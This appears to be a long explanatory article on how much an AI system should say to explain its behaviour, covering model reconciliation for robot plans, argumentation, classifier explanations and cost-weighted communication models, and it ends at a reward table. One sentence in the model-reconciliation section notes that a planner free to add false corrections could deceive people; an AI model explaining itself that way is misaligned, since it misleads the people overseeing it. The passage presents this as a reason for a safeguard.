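# How much an AI system should say to explain its behaviour: minimal explanations, the cost of information and what people perceive as necessary

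## What makes an explanation of an AI system's behaviour minimal?

A minimal explanation of an AI system's behaviour gives just enough information to account for what the system did. Researchers in explainable AI, which aims to make AI systems understandable to the people who deal with them, have formally defined minimal explanations in several ways and written algorithms to compute them. Experiments are needed to test separately whether people find these explanations sufficient.

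*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations on people using a scenario in which a robot searches a collapsed building while a human commander directs the operation from outside. The commander's map dates from before the disaster. Since then, rubble has blocked some passages and falling walls have opened others. Suppose the robot's map differs from the commander's in eight places, and the commander expects the robot to reach the stairwell through the loading bay. The robot instead turns into the east corridor, which the old map shows as walled off, and the commander asks why.

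The robot could transmit all eight changes, report only that the east corridor is now clear, or report nothing and drive on. Chakraborti and colleagues argue against transmitting everything because the commander is busy running the whole operation and may lose track of it amid irrelevant detail, and because the radio link may have little bandwidth. Sending nothing uses no bandwidth, but a commander who cannot make sense of the route may call off a good search.

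Each change to the map is an *item*, one separate piece of information in an explanation. The route is the robot's *plan*, the sequence of actions it proposes or carries out. A plan is *optimal* in a given model of the situation if no lower-cost plan reaches the goal in that model. The commander's *mental model* is what the commander believes about the building and about the robot's goal and abilities, which the robot can only estimate. The loading-bay route is the *foil*, the alternative that the person expected or has in mind when asking "why this?". The *cost of information* is everything needed to produce, send, read and understand an explanation, including the machine's resources and the commander's attention.

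The robot's route is impossible on the old map. It becomes possible once the commander knows that the east corridor is clear. Suppose it is then also shorter than any other route. Planning researchers use the term *model reconciliation* for explaining a plan by correcting a person's mental model until the plan is optimal in it. They call a set of corrections that achieves this a *complete explanation*, even if it omits seven of the eight changes.

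### Fewest items, no removable item, lowest cost

Even with a test of whether a set of items suffices, "minimal" can mean several things. A sufficient set may have the *fewest items* of any sufficient set. It may have *no removable item*, meaning that no proper part of it would suffice. Or it may have the *lowest total cost*, which is the sum of the costs assigned to its items.

A small example from abstract argumentation shows how these differ. Abstract argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network of arguments, some of which attack others, and works out which arguments a reasoner can accept together. In *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, Borg and Bex (2020) ask which other arguments explain why an argument A is accepted. In their running example, B attacks A, so A is acceptable only if something counters B. C attacks B, and although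 D attacks C, C attacks D in return, so the set {C} is sufficient. E also attacks B, but F attacks E, and E does not attack F. G can defend E because G and F attack each other, so {E, G} is also sufficient, as is {C, E, G}.

A remains acceptable if one removes either C, or both E and G, from {C, E, G}. Nothing more can be removed from the resulting sets, {E, G} and {C}, but only {C} has the fewest items.

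Borg and Bex put no prices on arguments. Suppose, though, that C takes a reader sixty seconds to follow while E and G take ten seconds each. Then {E, G} costs twenty seconds and {C} costs sixty, and the explanation with more items is the cheaper one. (Adding up prices is itself a simplification, since two items may be easier to grasp together than apart.)

A set with the fewest items never has a removable item, because removing it would leave a smaller set that was still sufficient. The same is true of the set with the lowest total cost, provided that every item costs something. If all items cost the same, the set with the lowest total cost is the one with the fewest items. The planning work on the rescue robot roughly assumes equal costs, because its underlying algorithm, as Chakraborti and colleagues note, treats all changes to the model equally. That seems reasonable for marks on a map,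 but it is harder to defend when one item is a blocked door and another is a change in the robot's goals.

Removing unnecessary items is often the easiest of the three aims. A program can start with all eight map changes, test the explanation without each one in turn, and drop that change for good if the rest still suffice. This takes eight tests, whereas a search for the fewest items may have to check many of the 256 possible sets. But the shortcut assumes that adding a true item never spoils an explanation. In planning it sometimes does, and then it may be possible to remove two items together even when no single item can be removed. A careful definition therefore has to require that no smaller subset of the items suffices.

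Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl included a minimality condition in their formal account of causes. Miller (2018) gives an informal version of the account in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field. The cause and the outcome must both have happened; the outcome would not have occurred if the events in the cause had gone differently; and the cause must contain no irrelevant events. Applied to explanations, this last condition means that no proper part of an explanation should be sufficient on its own. That rules out {C, E, G} but does not decide between {C} and {E, G}.

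### What "necessary" and "sufficient" can mean

An item can be necessary because it appears in every sufficient explanation. In a later and fuller treatment, *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, Borg and Bex (2024) prove that the arguments necessary for accepting A are exactly those that all sufficient sets have in common. Apart from A itself, the example above has no such arguments, because {C} and {E, G} share no member. But E is necessary in a weaker sense, because the explanation {E, G} fails without it.

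An example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, which Miller borrows, has both properties. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. The temperature and either mutation together explain the wings, so the temperature is part of both explanations. Each mutation is necessary to its own explanation, but the other mutation could take its place. Lipton argues that it is better to cite the temperature, even when we know which mutation the beetle had. If he is right, necessity in the strict sense has some influence on ordinary judgement, though one example is weak support for a claim about people in general.

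*Perceived necessity* is the person's judgement that an item has to be in the explanation. The commander may insist on hearing whether the corridor ceiling is sound, although the route is optimal on the corrected map without any information about the ceiling. Or the commander may have just seen the open corridor on the robot's camera and think the one formally necessary item doesn't need to be said.

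None of these is the same as being necessary for the outcome. In an example network from Borg and Bex, argument B attacks argument A, and C and E both attack B. D and C attack each other, and so do F and E. A cautious reasoner, who accepts only what holds on every defensible view of the dispute, does not accept A. The set {B} is sufficient to explain this, and so is {D, F}, because D and F together defeat both of B's attackers. However, if any one of B, D or F is deleted from the network, the cautious reasoner accepts A. All three therefore make a difference to the outcome, but the shortest explanation mentions only B. The rescue robot's route may likewise depend on a dozen facts about the building that people don't need to be told.

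"Sufficient" likewise has three senses. An explanation is formally sufficient if it meets a stated condition, such as making the plan optimal in the corrected mental model. It is sufficient for the person's task if it lets them do what the situation requires, such as deciding whether to send medics after the robot. "The east corridor is clear" passes the formal test but doesn't give the commander enough information to make that decision, because a gap wide enough for a small robot may be too narrow for a stretcher. *Perceived sufficiency* is the person's judgement that the explanation says enough. A commander who takes "clear" to mean "safe" will judge the explanation sufficient and send the medics.

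User studies often measure people's judgement of an explanation, because it is easy to ask for. In one experiment, Chakraborti and colleagues had participants play the robot and mark corrections on a teammate's faulty map to convince the teammate that a plan was correct and optimal. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, whether providing map updates had been necessary and sufficient to explain their plans. The ratings measure how explainers regard map updates as a kind of information, but not whether a teammate could have acted on any particular set of updates.

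### Why expect short explanations to be good?

One reason comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose account of conversation includes a maxim of quantity: say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Saying too little leaves the question open, while saying too much wastes time and can mislead, because a listener who assumes that the speaker is following the maxim will look for the point of every extra detail. If the robot adds that the west door has jammed, the commander may reasonably conclude that the door has something to do with the route. The maxim doesn't specify how much information is enough, because that depends on what the person is trying to do.

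Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and concluded that everyday explanations are selected, contrastive and social.

People rarely expect an explanation to give the whole cause of an event. Miller reports an analysis of a short story about a fatal car crash, whose causal chain contains over 20 events and 30 causes, though people cite only a handful of them. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred the single explanation that she was pregnant to the combination of too little exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. Perhaps they thought the three causes were less likely to occur together than one pregnancy. Tania Lombrozo tested this possibility with patients whose symptoms had either one cause or several, and gave some participants figures showing that several causes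 were more likely. The preference for a single cause weakened but did not disappear. People do not always prefer a single cause, however. In another study, they rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a more likely reason for his going to a restaurant than either half alone.

An explanation can leave out a lot because people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and an answer need only cite a difference between the two. Miller imagines a program that classifies images of spiders, beetles, flies and bees. If asked why an image shows a spider rather than a beetle, the program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. If asked why another image shows a fly rather than a beetle, it can't cite legs, since both have six, and has to cite the animal's five eyes, where a beetle has two. (The figures come from Miller's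 deliberately simple table.) The shortest good answer therefore depends on the foil, the alternative the person has in mind, which people often leave unspoken.

Explanations are social because the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. "Faulty seals" explains the loss of the space shuttle Challenger better than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the explosion required both. Everyone knows about the oxygen, and it was present at every successful launch.

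This is good evidence against telling people everything, but weaker evidence for judging whether an explanation is minimal by counting the items in it. The people in these studies picked out what was abnormal, what separated the fact from the foil and what the listener did not yet know, and their explanations were short as a result. Most of the research also concerns people explaining everyday events to other people. Miller wrote in 2018 that he knew of no study that used human cognitive biases to select an AI system's explanation from a set of causes.

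Designers of planning systems have adapted the three properties, as Chakraborti and colleagues describe. Each adaptation is sensible but loses something. The explanation is social in that the algorithm starts from the person's mental model, but that model is an estimate and may be out of date. It is selective in that the algorithm looks for the smallest number of corrections, but these may omit the one the commander cares about. It is contrastive in that the plan must be optimal in the corrected mental model, meaning at least as good as every foil, but that includes many more foils than the one the commander had in mind. Suppose the old map also shows a shorter route through the kitchens that the commander has never noticed and that rubble now blocks. A complete explanation then has to include the rubble, to rule out a route nobody was asking about, but it leaves out the state of the corridor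 ceiling, which the commander does want to know, because the plan is optimal without that correction.

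## How does a system find the smallest explanation that justifies a plan?

To explain a plan by model reconciliation, a system compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the person's mental model. It then looks for the smallest set of corrections to that estimate that would make the plan optimal in the corrected model. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) covers it much more fully.

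### Two models and a test

A planning model lists the goal, the facts that hold at the start, and the available actions. Every action has a cost, *preconditions* that must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. The cost of a plan in a model is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if an action's preconditions aren't met or the plan doesn't reach the goal.

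Call the robot's model R, the mental model H, and the mental model after an explanation H′. Write C(π, H′) for the cost of the plan π in H′, and Cmin(H′) for the cost of the cheapest plan there. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so C(π, R) = Cmin(R). The explanation is complete if the same is true in the corrected mental model:

C(π, H′) = Cmin(H′)

An item can help by changing either side of this equation. "The east corridor is clear" lowers the left side from infinity to the length of the robot's route. "Rubble blocks the kitchens" can raise the right side by ruling out a shorter route.

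The 2017 definition was looser than the 2021 one, which requires an explanation to close the gap between the cost of the plan and the cost of the lowest-cost alternative. Under the 2017 definition, any correction that narrowed this gap counted as an explanation, and completeness was a further requirement.

Each item changes one statement in H to match R, either by adding something the person doesn't know or by deleting something the person wrongly believes. The robot may not add anything that is false in R. Sreedharan and colleagues note that, without this restriction, a planner could give explanations that contradict its own model and so deceive people. The restriction doesn't guarantee that explanations are true, though, because R may be wrong. If the robot's sensors register a sheet of glass as an open corridor, the method will produce an explanation that is short and complete but false.

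### Four requirements and four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues set four requirements for explanations, and the 2021 paper keeps them.

*Completeness* is the condition above. *Conciseness* means having few items, on the grounds that people find longer explanations harder to process. Sreedharan and colleagues call length a first approximation to that difficulty. *Monotonicity* means that the plan stays optimal in the mental model whatever further true corrections the person learns. *Computability* is how easily the machine can find the explanation.

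An explanation may not have to hold up once the listener learns more. Sreedharan and colleagues note that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and may have to resolve conflicts when a patient finds out more. But they also mention physics teaching, where pupils learn Newton's laws at school and relativity at university. Few people would say that the school lessons explained nothing.

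The simplest kind of explanation is the *plan patch explanation*, which lists every difference between the robot's model and the person's that concerns an action in the plan. A program can produce this list by comparing the two models directly. But the list may include irrelevant differences and omit an important one. For example, the person may expect the robot to take a shortcut that uses an action outside its plan. If the shortcut wouldn't work, the list won't explain why, because it covers only the actions in the plan.

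The *full model difference*, known in the planning papers as a model patch explanation, lists every difference between the two models. Once the person has taken it in, H′ is identical to R, where the plan is optimal, so the person has nothing left to learn that could undo the explanation. But the list may be very long.

A *minimally complete explanation* is a complete explanation with the fewest items. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest complete explanation that no further true correction can undo. It has at least as many items as a minimally complete explanation, because it must also be complete.

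| Explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | no | yes | no | yes |
| Full model difference | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Minimally complete | yes | yes | no | uncertain |
| Minimally monotonic | yes | yes | yes | uncertain |

The ratings come from Sreedharan and colleagues, with "uncertain" replacing their question marks. A "no" means the definition doesn't guarantee the property. For example, a plan patch may still happen to be complete, and a minimally complete explanation may happen to last.

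### Eight possible explanations for one robot

Fetch is a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. It has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. Chakraborti and colleagues use Fetch as their running example, and the models are small enough to check by hand.

The robot has to carry a block from one place to another. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. Suppose that every action costs 1, so the plan costs 4. The person's model of the robot lacks three items:

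- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires crouching.
- C: tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

The robot also has a separate crouch action, which the person understands correctly. In the person's model, the robot could pick up the block, move and put it down at a cost of 3, so tucking the arm seems unnecessary. The three missing items give eight possible explanations, including the empty one.

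| Person learns | Cheapest plan in the corrected mental model | Robot's plan in that model | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | pick up, move, put down: 3 | costs 4 | no |
| A | pick up, tuck, move, put down: 4 | costs 4 | yes |
| B | pick up, crouch, move, put down: 4 | fails, because the robot never crouches | no |
| C | pick up, move, put down: 3 | costs 4 | no |
| A, B | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down: 5 | fails, because the robot never crouches | no |
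| A, C | pick up, tuck, move, put down: 4 | costs 4 | yes |
| B, C | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down: 4 | costs 4 | yes |
| A, B, C | pick up, tuck, move, put down: 4 | costs 4 | yes |

The complete explanations are {A}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The minimally complete one is {A}: the robot tucked its arm because it can't move otherwise.

But {A} can stop justifying the plan when the person learns more. Suppose the person later reads in the manual that the robot must also crouch before moving, which is item B. The person still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, which is item C, so the plan now appears to be missing a step. Someone who learns the three items in order will find the plan wasteful at first, sensible after A, impossible after B and sensible again after C, although every item is true.

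{A, C} and {B, C} do last, because each remains complete when the person learns the third item. No single item lasts, so these are the two minimally monotonic explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues give only {B, C} in their account of the example, and use it to show that a minimally complete explanation need not be part of a minimally monotonic one. {B, C} does not contain {A}, but {A, C}, which is also minimally monotonic, does. A robot that has already given A as its reason can therefore make the explanation last by adding C, whereas it would have to start again to give {B, C}.

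However, a person who knows only B and C will think that tucking and crouching are equally good ways for the robot to get low enough to move. {B, C} is still complete, because a tie with a rival plan is enough for completeness. If the person asks why the robot tucked its arm rather than just crouching, the answer is in item A, which {B, C} leaves out.

The complete explanations {A} and {B, C} have no items in common. None of the three items is therefore necessary in the strict sense of belonging to every complete explanation, although the robot has to say something.

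The example also shows two problems with removing unnecessary items one at a time. First, the result depends on the order of removal. If the program starts with {A, B, C} and drops A, the remaining pair, {B, C}, is complete, but neither item can then be removed, so the program stops with two items. If it drops B first, it reaches {A, C} and then {A}. Second, dropping C alone from the full set breaks the explanation, even though dropping B and C together leaves {A}, which is complete.

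### Searching through the possible models

To be sure of finding the fewest items, Chakraborti and colleagues search through the possible corrected models. Their program starts with the uncorrected mental model and keeps a queue of candidate explanations, shortest first. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the first candidate from the queue and applies those corrections to the mental model.
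2. It runs a planner on the corrected model to find out what the cheapest plan there costs.
3. If the robot's plan works in that model and costs no more, the program returns the candidate and stops.
4. Otherwise it extends the failed candidate by each remaining item in turn and adds the results to the queue, leaving out any model it has already examined.

The program tests all one-item explanations before any two-item explanation, so the first explanation to pass has the fewest items. With Fetch, it tests the empty explanation, which fails, and then the single items. It reaches {A} after four tests at most.

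The second step takes the most computation because each candidate is a new planning problem that the program has to solve optimally, and solving even one can be slow. The program also can't rule out larger candidates when a smaller one fails. For example, {B} fails but {B, C} passes.

The program can choose a good order in which to try candidates. Among candidates with the same number of items, it first tries corrections to actions that appear in either the robot's plan or the cheapest plan it has just found. If this rival plan is still cheaper than the robot's, a correction that touches no action in either plan leaves both costs unchanged, so the rival stays cheaper. At least one of the missing items must therefore concern an action in one of the two plans.

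The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the robot's model, where the person knows everything, and looks for the largest set of items that the robot can safely leave unsaid. With Fetch, leaving out A alone or B alone is safe, but leaving out C is not, because the person would then have {A, B}. The program can therefore skip every other explanation without C, such as {A}, since learning the remaining items would bring the person back to {A, B}. Leaving out both A and B also fails. The program finds in five tests that the robot can leave out only one item, either A or B.

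Skipping candidates this way can save a lot of work. Chakraborti and colleagues tried it on four Blocksworld problems in which the models differed in ten places, giving 1,024 possible combinations. The program examined 128 of them in one problem, 64 in another and 32 in each of the other two.

They also propose an approximate search for minimally complete explanations, which takes less computation and replaces the planner's optimality test with three rules. The robot's plan must work in the corrected model. It must also have a lower cost there than in the person's original model, or else the plan the person expected must no longer work. And every action in the robot's plan must supply something that a later action or the goal needs. {A} passes all three rules in the Fetch example. But the rules don't guarantee completeness. For example, "The east corridor is clear" would pass because it makes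 an impossible route possible, even if the commander's map still showed a shorter one.

### How short the explanations are, and how long they take to find

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the methods on three standard planning domains: Blocksworld, where a robot arm restacks blocks; Rover, where a vehicle explores a planet; and Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. They created each mental model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. The table gives the range over four problems in each domain. The times for minimally complete explanations come from the search that tries relevant corrections first.

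| | Blocksworld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the full model difference | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Items in the plan patch | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Items in the minimally monotonic explanation | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Items in the minimally complete explanation | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Seconds to find the minimally monotonic explanation | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |
| Seconds to find the minimally complete explanation | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |

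In the first Blocksworld problem, for instance, the models differed in ten places, five of which concerned actions in the plan. The robot could justify the plan with two items, or with three if the explanation had to stay valid after the person learned of other differences.

Chakraborti and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a minimally complete explanation is shorter than a minimally monotonic one, which is far shorter than the full difference. Their results support the first part only in Blocksworld. In the other eight problems, the two kinds of explanation had the same number of items. When the lengths are equal, a system can give an explanation that stays valid as the person learns more, without making it longer, if it chooses the right one among the shortest complete explanations.

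How much the smallest explanation leaves out also varies a great deal. In Rover, one or two of the ten differences were enough, while in Logistics the robot had to mention four or all five. The plan patch, which is meant to be concise, covered nearly everything in both domains.

I would not use these proportions to estimate how much a robot could leave out of its explanations to real people, because random deletions are a poor imitation of human error.

 

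People don't forget preconditions at random, and someone who asks about a plan probably has mistaken beliefs relevant to it. The deletions also created only gaps in the person's knowledge, not false beliefs about what an action requires or does.

Search time grows quickly with the number of differences between the models. In a separate set of four Blocksworld problems, finding a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places. With ten differences, it took between 48 and 6,850 seconds. The longest search lasted nearly two hours, which is too long for a commander waiting to hear why the robot has turned into the east corridor.

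Finding a lasting explanation usually took even longer, but in Logistics it was faster. Almost every item there was necessary, so the search that starts from the robot's model had little more to examine once leaving out an item made the explanation fail, while the search that starts from the person's model had to work up through nearly all the combinations.

In ten of the twelve problems, the approximate search returned as many items as the exact search. In the other two, both in Logistics, it returned three items, while the exact search returned five. Those three-item explanations can't have been complete, because the smallest complete explanation had five items. Outside Logistics, the approximation saved very little time.

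### Faster methods

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, treat the problem as one of logical proof. The system's knowledge implies a conclusion that the person's knowledge doesn't, and the task is to find the fewest statements the person would have to add to their knowledge to derive it.

One of their examples is easier to follow if the rescue robot supplies the content. Suppose the robot has five statements:

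1. The route goes through the east corridor or the loading bay.
2. The loading-bay route requires an open door.
3. The door is shut.
4. The loading-bay route requires a clear ramp.
5. The ramp is not clear.

Together they imply that the route goes through the east corridor. The commander knows only that the door is shut.

The program first tests whether the commander can already derive the conclusion. The commander can't, so the program looks for a smallest group of the robot's statements whose removal would block the proof. Statement 1 is such a group by itself, so every explanation must include it. The program then tests statement 1 alone, which is not enough. Removing statements 2 and 4 together would also block the proof, because without them nothing rules out the loading bay. Every explanation must therefore include at least one of those two. The program now tries a smallest set that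 contains a member of each group found so far, such as statements 1 and 2. With these, the commander, who already knows that the door is shut, can complete the proof, so the program stops.

A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every group. Each failed test adds a group, which narrows the choice. The first set to pass must be a smallest one. The explanation about the ramp would have taken three statements.

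If the person believes something that contradicts the system's knowledge, the program first deletes a minimal set of the conflicting beliefs. It then minimises the size of the explanation, counting only the statements it adds. A real explanation would presumably also have to mention the deleted beliefs, so the explanation it finds may not be the shortest to deliver. Vasileiou and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms the 2017 search when explanations are long or the two models differ in many places.

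No method is likely to be fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) places the problem of deciding whether an explanation within a given size exists in a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. The problem is hard because it contains one search inside another. The program must search for a small set of corrections, and for each set it must check that no other possible plan is better.

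Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) write in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most existing methods still search blindly, and that the available shortcuts are rudimentary. They translate the search into a game between two planners, in which a leader proposes an explanation and a follower checks whether it is valid, so that existing planning software can do the searching.

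### What the method takes for granted

The basic method requires an exact copy of the person's beliefs, written in the same planning language as the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would have to learn these beliefs, and later versions allow for several possible models of what the person believes.

Errors in the mental model can make a minimal explanation fail. Suppose the Fetch robot estimates that the person lacks A, B and C, but the person already knows B. The robot gives A as its reason. The person now knows A and B, and the plan still appears to be missing a step. Either of the lasting explanations would have worked, because they remain complete whatever other true items the person knows. Monotonicity therefore also protects against underestimating what the person knows, but not against false beliefs that are missing from the robot's estimate.

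The method also assumes that the person can plan as well as the system, so that someone who learns A will see at once that no better plan remains. This is reasonable for a plan with four actions but much less so for a delivery schedule with forty. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the test so that the plan only has to come within a set margin of the optimum. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note that even a person with a perfectly accurate model may be unable to tell whether a plan is valid or optimal. They suggest letting people name the alternative plans (foils) they have in mind, so that the explanation only has to show that the system's plan is at least as good as those. This can shorten the explanation, but the person may then name another foil.

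It is also questionable whether a plan has to be optimal before a system can explain it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) raises this objection for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous change, such as a vehicle whose battery drains as it drives. Optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case, so a system cannot always apply the completeness test.

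The equal weighting of items is easier to relax. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the search could give each correction a different weight with no other change to the algorithm.

### Minimal sufficient reasons for classifiers

Researchers also compute minimal explanations for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Each item in such an explanation is a feature of the input rather than a correction to someone's beliefs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a minimal sufficient reason, or *abductive explanation*. It is a set of features that guarantees the classification, whatever values the other features take, and no smaller subset of it also guarantees the classification. For a program that labels anything with eight legs a spider, "eight legs"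 is such a reason.

"Minimal" here means only that no item can be removed. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, because the definition already covers every possible value of the other features. The distinction in the Fetch example between {A}, which is complete for now, and {A, C}, which lasts, therefore doesn't arise.

A set of features is sufficient if it determines what the classifier will do, regardless of what the person reading the explanation already knows or expects, so this definition doesn't include a mental model either.

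For images, the features are usually pixels, and a list of pixels means little to most people. Canizales and colleagues instead use visual concepts such as "harbour" and "forest". They locate each concept in the classifier's internal representation of an image using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They can then erase chosen concepts from the representation and see whether the classification changes. For one picture of a ship, keeping only "harbour" was enough to preserve the classification.

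To be certain that a set of concepts is sufficient, the program would have to test it against every combination of the other concepts, which is impossible with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that if the classifier gives its original output with some concepts erased, restoring any of them won't change that output. The program then only has to erase everything outside the set and check whether the output stays the same. They offer experimental evidence for the assumption. Where it fails, the program may accept a set that, like {A} in the Fetch example, is sufficient by itself but not when another concept is present.

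One of their search procedures uses hitting sets, much as Vasileiou and colleagues do. It alternates between finding sets of concepts that preserve the classification and finding sets whose erasure changes it, since every set of the first kind must share a concept with every set of the second.

A single classification can have many minimal explanations. For pictures of cars that one network classified correctly, a search procedure found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets per image. For satellite images of lakes that another network misclassified as pasture, the average was over 10,000. Knowing that an explanation is minimal therefore hardly helps a system decide which one to give.

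Canizales and colleagues choose among explanations by looking for ones that apply to many images. In most of the cases they studied, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images, and explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones. Part of that advantage may arise because they count two sets that differ in a single concept as different explanations, so the coverage of a long explanation can be split among many near-duplicates.

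Some of the widely applicable explanations were strange. One of the top five for images that CLIP correctly classified as ships combined the concepts "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Because the set is minimal, the other three concepts would not pass the test without "sausage". A person editing the explanation would probably delete "sausage" first, and the result would be more sensible but would no longer account for what the classifier did.

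## How is the value of a piece of information weighed against its cost?

Methods that search for the explanation with the fewest items start from a fixed goal that it must achieve. A minimally complete explanation, for instance, must make the plan optimal in the person's mental model, even if the last item takes a busy commander a minute to absorb and doesn't change what the commander does next. A system could instead estimate each item's benefit to the person and its cost, and include the item only when the benefit is greater.

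### What an explanation costs

The system first has to find the explanation, and the longest search by Chakraborti and colleagues took nearly two hours for a single plan.

Having to explain an answer can also make the answer worse. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid of coloured squares. The model solved 93 puzzles when it only had to give the answer. When it had to write a program that anyone could run against the worked examples, the best method solved 68. The comparison was not quite even, because the answer-only runs used more calls to the model. Requiring programs also had a benefit, because the system could check them against the examples to decide when to stop. Stopping once it had two different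 programs that fitted all the examples saved up to 38% of the permitted calls without lowering the score.

Sending an explanation usually takes almost no resources, though the rescue robot's weak radio link is an exception. Reading and checking it take the person time and effort. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) points out that the author of a scientific paper has to structure an argument clearly only once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to put in effort again. The same applies to a machine's explanations. If a thousand people will read one, saving each of them ten seconds saves nearly three hours in total, which justifies a good deal of extra work by the machine.

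Reading also takes attention away from other work. A commander who is reading about a corridor isn't watching the other robots. This cost depends more on when the message arrives than on the message itself. The same ten-second message may have almost no cost during a quiet spell and a high one while a second team is calling for help.

None of these costs depends closely on the number of items or words. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, discuss a fire caused by a short circuit that was also the most noteworthy event of the year. "The short circuit caused the fire" is normally the easier explanation to follow. But a listener who remembers the event and has never heard the term "short circuit" will find "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" easier, although it is longer. Similarly, a corridor's code on the building plan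 is shorter than "the passage east of the stairwell", but the commander may have to look it up.

Leaving an item out can also mean that the listener has to infer it. If Alice says she is tanned because she was in Rome, Bob can work out that it was sunny there. Harding and colleagues note that if this inference took him real effort, the fuller explanation might take less effort overall.

### A speaker who weighs usefulness against cost

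Harding and colleagues formally model how a cooperative speaker chooses an explanation. Their model is meant for conversations between people, but the speaker could also be a robot. It extends the *rational speech act* framework, which linguists and psychologists use to model how speakers and listeners reason about each other.

In one example, Bob comes home to find that someone has taken his milk. Charlie, Dana or both must have taken it, and Bob wants to confront whoever did. He asks Alice, a fourth roommate who knows what happened.

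Write *w* for a way things might be. Here there are three: only Charlie took the milk, only Dana did, or both did. Prior(w) is the probability Bob gives to w before Alice answers, and m is a message she might send. The account starts with a *literal listener*, who rules out every possibility in which m is false and keeps the relative odds of the others:

L₀(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) if m is true in w, and 0 otherwise

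The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A message of the form "because X" is true only if X was a cause of what happened. "Charlie took the milk" therefore rules out the possibility that only Dana did, but leaves open that both did.

The listener then acts. Let R(a, w) be the reward for taking action a when w is the case. The probability that he chooses a after hearing m is

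π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(α · Σ L₀(w | m) · R(a, w))

where the sum runs over every w and gives the reward he expects from a. The function exp turns expected rewards into positive weights that grow with the reward. The number α measures how reliably he picks the best action. At α = 0 he chooses at random, and as α grows he comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

Alice can work all this out in advance. The usefulness of a message, U(m, w), is the reward she can expect Bob to obtain in the situation w that she knows to be real:

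U(m, w) = Σ π₀(a | m) · R(a, w)

where the sum runs over his possible actions. Her choice then follows the speaker rule:

S(m | w) ∝ exp(β · [U(m, w) − Cost(m)])

S(m | w) is the probability that she sends m, and β measures how reliably she picks the best message. Cost(m) is a single number that combines the costs of producing and processing the message. Harding and colleagues don't include the attention a message takes away from other work, but a designer could add it to Cost(m).

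The account ends with a listener who knows that Alice chooses in this way. This *pragmatic listener* asks how likely she would have been to send m in each situation, and not merely whether m is true there:

L(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) · S(m | w)

He then picks an action as before, but using these beliefs. Write π(a | m) for the probability that he chooses a after hearing m, and πprior(a) for the probability that he would have chosen it with no message at all. Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by the difference it makes to his reward:

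Goodness(m, w) = Σ π(a | m) · R(a, w) − Σ πprior(a) · R(a, w)

A negative value means the listener would have done better without the explanation. Goodness has no cost term, so a long, tedious explanation can score highest even when the speaker rule would select a shorter one.

### When another item is worth adding

Let m⁺ be the message m with one more item. Dividing the speaker rule for m⁺ by the rule for m gives

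S(m⁺ | w) / S(m | w) = exp(β · {[U(m⁺, w) − U(m, w)] − [Cost(m⁺) − Cost(m)]})

For any positive β, this ratio is greater than 1 exactly when the first difference is larger than the second. The item is worth adding if it improves the person's decision by more than it adds to the cost. A system that is unsure of the real situation can average the improvement over the possible ones.

Harding and colleagues give Bob the following rewards, which they describe as arbitrary:

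| Bob confronts | Only Charlie took it | Only Dana took it | Both took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dana | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

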